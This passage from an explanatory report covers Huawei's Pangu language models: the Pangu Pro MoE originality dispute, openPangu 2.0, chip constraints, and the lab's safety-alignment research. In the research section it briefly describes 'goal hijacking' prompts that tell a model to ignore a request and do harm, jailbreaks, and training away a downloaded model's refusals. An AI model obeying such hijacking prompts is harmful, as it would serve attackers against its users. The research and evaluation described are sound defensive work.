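A batch of 16 tokens needs 16 × 8 = 128 expert calculations. With one group per chip, every chip does exactly 16. With ordinary routing, the busiest chip might do 22 and the least busy 10, and the layer would take 22/16 of the ideal time, or nearly 40% longer. Tang and colleagues measure this with an imbalance score, the difference between the highest and lowest load divided by the number of tokens. The score would be (22 − 10)/16 = 0.75 in this example, and it is always 0 with grouped routing. When they simulated ordinary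 routing for batches of 16 tokens, some imbalance was almost certain.

The actual training run split the experts over two sets of chips instead of eight. Each set held four groups of experts, so the load was still equal. The gap in running time between chips shrank by more than half, but some of it remained because other steps also take varying amounts of time.

With this grouping, a token whose two best experts are in the same group can use only one of them. Measuring how much this affects accuracy would require training the same model with both kinds of routing. Tang and colleagues instead compared how evenly their model and DeepSeek-V2 distributed tokens among experts. The busiest expert in DeepSeek-V2 handled up to 30% of tokens, while each expert in Pangu Pro MoE handled about 12.5%. They also reported that Pangu Pro MoE produced 18% more text per second than a dense model with 32 billion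 parameters, but any mixture of experts with so few active parameters should be faster than such a model. Its accuracy was about level with that of Qwen3-32B, higher on science questions (73.7% against 68.2%) and lower on programming (59.6% against 62.6%).

### The originality dispute

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE for anyone to download at the end of June 2025. Within days, an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that Huawei had built the model from Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. The group calculated how widely the attention parameters were spread in each layer of both models. It reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two sets of values, where 1 would be a perfect match, and argued that such a pattern survives further training and can therefore show which model another was built from.

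Critics replied that unrelated models can also correlate strongly on this measure. The objection is serious because the spread of parameters may well change from the first layer to the last in a similar way in many Transformers. A figure of 0.927 means little unless we know how often independently trained models score as high. The two models do have the same number of layers (48), width (5,120) and number of attention heads, but these values are common, and the 13-billion-parameter PanGu-α of 2021 already had that width.

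The reuse that HonestAGI alleged is technically quite feasible. PanGu-Σ had inherited its parameters from a dense model in much the same way, although that model was Huawei's own and Huawei fully disclosed the reuse. Alibaba's licence for Qwen2.5-14B would also have allowed it, with attribution. The accusation was damaging mainly because Huawei had presented Pangu Pro MoE as trained from the beginning on its Ascend chips, and so as evidence of what the chips could do.

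An anonymous letter followed from someone who claimed to work on Pangu. Its title referred to the "bitterness and darkness" of the model's development at the lab, according to the Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) article *华为人才离职创业公司估值1亿美元，曾获北大智能科学系博士学位* (2026). The writer accused the team of copying other companies' models and aimed the letter largely at Wang. The writer may have had inside knowledge, but nobody has publicly confirmed who it was.

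The lab responded in a public statement, acknowledging that some basic components used code from other open models. It said that it had kept the copyright notices in the files, as the licences require. Yangcheng Evening News quotes this part of the statement at length. Reusing code in this way is normal and does not show where the model's parameters came from. The lab denied that it had built the model by further training another company's model.

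Reuters reported both the accusation and the denial but could not find out who was behind HonestAGI. No independent investigation appears to have settled the matter since. Investors in Wang's new company told the Chinese outlet LatePost that they had looked into the affair and found no problem with him, but they had money at stake and published no evidence. Records of the training run, with copies of the model saved along the way, would be far more convincing than the correlation or the denial if an outsider could examine them.

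### Yu's takeover and openPangu 2.0

Within a few months, a more senior executive took control of Pangu. Securities Times reported that Huawei Cloud merged its Pangu departments into others in August 2025, but denied that it was cutting the project. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, says that the company put him in charge of Pangu shortly before the national holiday on 1 October. He also oversaw the company's AI strategy as head of the board that approves its major product investments. An insider told Li Na that research without short-term commercial prospects might now face stricter scrutiny. Wang remained the lab's director until the following March, so he ran Pangu's development under Yu for about six months.

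At Huawei's developer conference on 12 June 2026, Yu said that Huawei had been a pioneer of large models but had not done the job well, and he promised to make Pangu first in China and eventually in the world, according to Huang Yu (黄昱) in *余承东开始反思盘古大模型了* (2026). He also presented openPangu 2.0, a family of two mixture-of-experts models. Huawei released the smaller model, openPangu-2.0-Flash, on 30 June. It has 92 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active. The larger model, openPangu-2.0-Pro, followed on 31 July with 505 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active. Ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技) reported both release dates in *余承东说到做到* (2026).

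Both models can process about 512,000 tokens at once, which suits agents working on long tasks. Attention over that much text takes a lot of computation, so two thirds of the layers attend only to nearby tokens, while the rest select a limited number of relevant tokens from the whole text. Huawei pre-trained the models on about 34 trillion tokens, then used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for reasoning, general questions, agent tasks and programming, and distilled these into one model.

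Huawei's technical report gives benchmark results for the two openPangu models but none for competitors, according to Zhidx's (智东西) *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026). Pro did far better than Flash on factual knowledge. Huawei also concedes in the report that there is a clear gap between its models and the best ones on complex, real-world software engineering. This is a significant weakness in models designed as agents, since programming is one of the main uses of agents. The coverage by Zhidx, Ifeng Tech and Huang does not mention Noah's Ark Lab, and it is unclear how much of openPangu 2.0 is the lab's work.

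### How far the chips held Pangu back

Huawei stopped at 505 billion parameters, although American companies had gone well beyond a trillion. Yu said Huawei had supplied so many Ascend chips to other Chinese companies that it had too few left to train a trillion-parameter model, and that such training was also very expensive.

In an August 2026 interview with LatePost, carried by NetEase (网易) as *对谈华为前大模型负责人王云鹤* (2026), Wang also said that chips were extremely scarce in 2025, when the team had to train models of many sizes at once, some already promised to customers. But he rejected the idea that Pangu's weaknesses proved Ascend inadequate. He said Ascend could affect how fast he built a model, but not whether he could build it.

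Wang also described problems unrelated to chips. When he began working on Pangu's basic components in mid-2024, it had no tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and treated every Chinese character as a separate token. The word for "artificial intelligence", 人工智能, would take four tokens where a tokenizer might need one or two, and every extra token requires more computation. Some colleagues believed that a strong enough model would not need anything better. Wang's account must refer to a particular generation of the model, because PanGu-α had used an ordinary tokenizer in 2021. Pangu Ultra also had one, with 153,376 entries.

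A common rule of thumb makes it possible to check both men's claims:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to calculate the correction. This estimate excludes failed runs, some of the attention arithmetic and all training after pre-training.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations |
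|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-Σ (2023) | 1,085 billion | about 13 billion | 0.33 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Pangu Ultra (2025) | 135 billion | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Pangu Pro MoE (2025) | 72 billion | 16.5 billion | 13 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| openPangu-2.0-Pro (2026) | 505 billion | 18 billion | 34 trillion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

PanGu-Σ had the most parameters of these models but took by far the least computation to train. Huawei could give it more than a trillion parameters in 2023 because few of them were active at a time and the model was trained on little text. OpenPangu-2.0-Pro, the 2026 flagship, took only about a third as much computation as Pangu Ultra had a year earlier.

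Yu's explanation therefore cannot be quite right if taken literally. A trillion-parameter model with the same proportion of active parameters as openPangu-2.0-Pro would have about 36 billion of them. Training it on 34 trillion tokens would take 7.3 × 10²⁴ operations, fewer than Pangu Ultra took. Mixtures of experts do use the chips less efficiently. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30% of the theoretical maximum for a 718-billion-parameter model that Huawei trained on about 6,000 chips, compared with 52% for Pangu Ultra. Tang and colleagues give that maximum as 256 trillion operations per second for each chip. At these rates, Pangu Ultra would have occupied its 8,192 chips for about 113 days, and the trillion-parameter model would need them for about 134. Memory would not be an obstacle either, since those chips had over 500 terabytes between them.

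So Huawei had almost certainly assembled enough chips for such a run by 2025. It is less clear whether it could spare them for four or five months in 2026, because customers were waiting for Ascend chips and Huawei had other Pangu models to train. Yu was probably describing a choice about who gets the chips.

Wang's claim is better supported, at least in its narrow form. Pangu Ultra shows that Ascend chips can complete a very large training run without the model breaking down. But developers rarely get a model right the first time, and a team that has to wait months for chips can try fewer designs and correct fewer mistakes. Wang himself estimated that by July 2025 the 718-billion-parameter model had only caught up with the weakest of the leading models.

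## Research on safety and alignment

By 2023 the lab's researchers were publishing on alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers and users intend. Much of this work aims to make models refuse harmful requests. One of the lab's methods began in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, rather than in language processing.

### A running safety budget

Researchers often make a reinforcement-learning program, called an agent, safer by limiting the average harm it causes. But an agent can meet an average limit of 10 units even if it causes 20 units of harm in half its runs and none in the other half. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, wanted every run to stay within the limit. They gave the example of landing a plane, where a 99% chance of safety may not be enough.

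Their agent starts each run with a safety budget, d. What remains of the budget, z, becomes part of the agent's state, the information it uses to choose an action. Each action has a safety cost l, which is never negative, and the budget changes by this rule:

z_{t+1} = (z_t − l_t) / γ, with z_0 = d

The discount factor γ makes later costs count for less if it is below 1. Sootla and colleagues set it to 1 in their experiments, so the rule becomes plain subtraction. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent takes three actions that cost 3, 5 and 4:

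1. The budget falls from 10 to 7.
2. It falls from 7 to 2.
3. It falls from 2 to −2, so the agent has overspent.

While z, the remaining budget, is zero or more, the agent's score depends only on how well it does its task. Once z is negative, every further step brings a large fixed penalty, whatever the agent does. In one experiment the penalty was 200 a step, while doing the task badly lowered the score by at most 1. The agent in the example could have avoided a penalty by choosing a third action that used less of the budget, but only if it knew that it had just 2 left. When Sootla and colleagues hid z from an agent balancing a double pendulum, it became too cautious, left part of its budget unused and did the task much worse.

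The method changes the environment rather than the learning algorithm, so it works with many existing algorithms. For each algorithm tested, the team trained five agents and ran each one 100 times. On a simple pendulum task, every run using the method stayed within the safety limit, while agents trained to reduce average harm sometimes exceeded it. In a harder simulation, where a robot had to reach a goal without entering unsafe areas, a few runs using the method still exceeded the limit.

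The phrase "almost surely safe" in the paper's subtitle means safe with probability one. The proof assumes an ideal agent and an infinite penalty, but in practice the penalty is finite and training is imperfect. Even 500 runs without a violation would not rule out a failure rate of about half a percent. The method also does nothing to prevent violations during training, which would matter a great deal for a physical robot.

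*Sauté RL* lists its Huawei authors under Huawei R&D UK, so it is not strictly a Noah's Ark paper. One of those authors, Haitham Bou-Ammar, was at the lab by 2025, when he and others there adapted the method to language models.

### The budget applied to text

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, treat writing as a series of actions. The state is the user's prompt, the answer so far and the remaining budget, and each new token is an action. A separate network, the cost model, scores the harmfulness of the growing answer, and the program deducts these scores from a budget of 10. Their system, InferenceGuard, does not change the language model's parameters. It searches through possible answers as follows:

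1. The language model writes 128 alternative continuations, each 32 tokens long.
2. InferenceGuard gives a prohibitive penalty to any continuation that has used up the budget.
3. It ranks the others by helpfulness, as judged by another network, and keeps the best quarter.
4. The language model continues from these, and the process repeats until the answers are complete or reach 128 tokens.

If no continuation is safe, the program tries again and blocks the tokens that already failed at each position. A second version adds a critic, a network with about 0.7 billion parameters that takes the language model's internal state as input. The critic predicts whether an unfinished answer will end within budget, so the search can drop an answer that is harmless so far but likely to become harmful.

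Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on two language models, Alpaca-7B and the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3, using prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection for testing safety. They compared it with four other methods. Best-of-N generates many complete answers and picks one, while beam search selects among partial answers, as InferenceGuard does. ARGS scores each possible next token, and RECONTROL adjusts the language model's internal numbers. The team added a weighted penalty for harm to each of the four and, for best-of-N and beam search, also tried a limit on harm. The table gives each method's safest result, with the average helpfulness score in brackets.

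| Method | Alpaca: safe answers | Beaver: safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 29.5% (6.15) | 75.9% (5.83) |
| RECONTROL | 29.7% (6.19) | 75.9% (5.91) |
| Beam search with budget | 61.8% (8.69) | 97.4% (10.31) |
| Best-of-N with budget | 65.7% (7.78) | 97.8% (9.01) |
| ARGS | 81.6% (0.19) | 98.4% (0.01) |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% (6.81) | 100% (10.27) |

ARGS looks fairly safe here, but its helpfulness scores were near zero because its answers were often incoherent fragments. The budget itself improved safety. With 500 answers to choose from, best-of-N made Alpaca safe 65.7% of the time with a budget, compared with 54.0% with a penalty for harm. InferenceGuard is much slower than the model alone, taking 71 seconds per answer on Alpaca instead of about one.

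A safety rate of 91% is well short of "almost surely". The theorem describes the best possible way of choosing tokens and assumes that a safe way exists. The actual search covers only a limited sample of the language model's likely outputs, and for some prompts Alpaca may produce nothing acceptable.

The 100% for Beaver has a different weakness, because Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to steer the answers and to grade them. If the cost model scores dangerous advice as harmless, InferenceGuard lets it through and the evaluation counts it as safe. Searching through many candidates might make this worse, because it gives the system more chances to find a helpful answer that is harmful but scored as harmless. The result therefore shows only that no answer exceeded the budget according to this cost model. Human judges, or a cost model that played no part in the search, would provide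 a much better test. Ji and colleagues also left jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, to future work.

### Learning from bad answers

InferenceGuard leaves the model as it is and filters what it writes. An earlier method from the lab and HKUST changes the model through further training. The usual approach, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model on good answers written or selected by people. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gaining Wisdom from Setbacks*, also used bad answers, together with explanations of what was wrong with them. Training a model directly on bad answers could teach it to produce more of them. But the researchers had noticed that even a model without safety training was better at explaining the harm in an answer than at avoiding it. They used this ability in four steps:

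1. They asked a model for deliberately "harmful, unethical and offensive" answers. This raised the share of harmful answers from 47% to 72%.
2. They told the model that an answer might be harmful and asked it to explain why.
3. They fine-tuned the model to produce the same explanation without the hint. The training data also included ordinary good answers.
4. When using the finished model, they added a reminder to be harmless to the prompt.

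Unless the hint is removed in the third step, the model can learn to call an answer harmful whenever the prompt suggests it is. In one comparison, keeping the hint reduced the share of harmless answers from 71.0% to 67.4%.

Chen and colleagues tried the method on Alpaca with 1,523 prompts on harmful subjects. GPT-4 judged the answers, and people checked its judgements.

| Training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness on ordinary requests (out of 10) |
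|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original Alpaca | 52.5% | 6.21 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.0% | 6.27 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 64.1% | 6.30 |
| Mistake analysis, with Alpaca's own explanations | 72.4% | 6.38 |
| Mistake analysis, with GPT-3.5's explanations | 74.1% | 6.31 |

One prompt asked how to plant drugs on someone to get him arrested. After ordinary fine-tuning, Alpaca still suggested a way to do it, but after mistake analysis it refused. Mistake analysis scored over nine points higher than ordinary fine-tuning, a substantial gain, without making the model less helpful. The gain seems to depend on the quality of the explanations, and the reminder in the fourth step probably does not explain it. When Alpaca wrote its explanations without being told that the answers might be harmful, the method reached only 63.3%, almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning. More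 than a quarter of the answers from the version that relied on Alpaca alone were still harmful.

The researchers also used the method on ChatGLM, a Chinese-English model that already had safety training. They tested it on "goal hijacking", in which a prompt contains an innocent request followed by an instruction to ignore it and do something harmful. ChatGLM answered harmlessly 68.4% of the time at first, 77.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 85.3% after mistake analysis. The best rival method scored 82.4%. With only 136 prompts in the test, mistake analysis produced 11 more harmless answers than ordinary fine-tuning and four more than the best rival, and a difference of four is too small to be strong evidence that it works better than that rival.

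This research used Huawei's Ascend chips and software, but neither paper tested a Pangu model. The experiments in one paper used Alpaca and ChatGLM, and those for InferenceGuard used Alpaca and Beaver. There is no public evidence that Huawei put either method into a product.

### Safety as a selling point for Pangu

As the lab's director, Wang Yunhe saw a commercial use for safety. In his interview carried by NetEase (网易), he said that Pangu's strategy was to serve business customers and that it could stand out on safety. He said the business market would open up if Pangu scored five points higher than its rivals on safety, even if it scored two points lower on general tests. The plan was for the second half of 2025, and he suggested that the originality dispute had interrupted it.

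Wang did not name a safety test, and his word, 安全 (*anquan*), can mean either "safety" or "security". He said it suited business customers and Pangu's character as a home-grown Chinese product. That description seems to fit protecting company data and avoiding dependence on foreign suppliers at least as well as it fits the refusals that the lab's researchers measured.

In Chinese regulation, safety also covers content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. Developers must register public chatbots with the government in a process that tests for these, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The authorities had registered 302 such systems by the end of 2024. A national standard also asks developers to keep personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless they have permission. In *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET's English translation of the standard, the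 translators warn that its stricter measures may be hard to enforce.

Huawei has released one model with safety as its main feature, and it was not a Pangu model. In September 2025 the company introduced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of DeepSeek's model that blocks politically sensitive as well as harmful content, as Business Today's *DeepSeek R1 Safe AI model launched by Huawei with focus on safety* (2025) reported. Huawei worked with Zhejiang University on it, according to TechRepublic's *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Rules*. The model has no confirmed link to Noah's Ark Lab. A high safety score for such a model would partly measure political censorship, so it could not be compared directly with the safety rates in the lab's papers.

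It is hard to say how safe the current Pangu models are by any of these definitions. Zhidx's (智东西) detailed account of the openPangu 2.0 technical report covers tests of general ability, reasoning and agent tasks, but includes no safety scores. It also mentions weaknesses in existing alignment methods, but the problem it describes is logical errors during long tasks, which concerns reliability rather than safety.

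Safety results for these models would be useful because of how Huawei trained them. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of recent language models, found that distillation and other training after the first stage noticeably affect safety. Huawei used both to train openPangu 2.0. Huawei also lets anyone download the models, and one version of the smaller model had almost 40,000 downloads in a month. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can do so without a filter such as InferenceGuard, or train away the model's refusals.

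### Huawei's commitments

Huawei did sign the Chinese industry's AI Safety Commitments of December 2024. The text of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists Huawei Technologies among the first 17 signatories, along with Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The companies promised to:

- set up safety teams and name a person responsible
- have experts try to provoke harmful behaviour before each release or update, known as red-teaming
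- protect training data and users' data
- secure the hardware and software that run their models
- tell the public about their models' limits and risks
- research the risks of new applications, such as agents, and publish the findings

These promises are voluntary and carry no deadlines or penalties. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, points out that they closely resemble the commitments that mostly Western companies had made at a summit in Seoul that May. The main difference is that the Seoul signatories agreed to set red lines for severe risks and to say what they would do if a model crossed them. Companies that signed the Chinese text committed only to "realistic safety risk baselines", which each company defines for itself. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul.

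A revised version, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (July 2025), added promises to prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk situations and to cooperate internationally. It also dropped an earlier reference to "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, which arguably makes it weaker on loss of control. The announcement did not list signatories, and it is unclear whether Huawei adopted the new text.

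It is also uncertain whether Huawei has published its own policy on severe risks that says which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release. The company has contributed to several broader documents. Huawei's *Thinking Ahead About Security and Privacy Protection* (2019) came from its security and privacy office and Shield Lab, a sister lab of Noah's Ark Lab in the 2012 Laboratories. Huawei also co-wrote China Unicom's *人工智能安全治理白皮书（2025）* (2025), a white paper on AI safety governance. Huawei and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped produce another white paper, on the security of AI agents, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *First White Paper on AI Agent Security Governance* (2025).

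These company documents do not commit Noah's Ark Lab to any particular research, and the lab's papers are not evidence that Huawei has kept its promises. *Gaining Wisdom from Setbacks* appeared more than a year before the company signed any commitments, and a method that makes Alpaca safer does not show that anyone red-teamed Pangu before its release. Published test results for each Pangu model would be better evidence, and Huawei's commitment to inform the public about risks gives it a reason to provide them.
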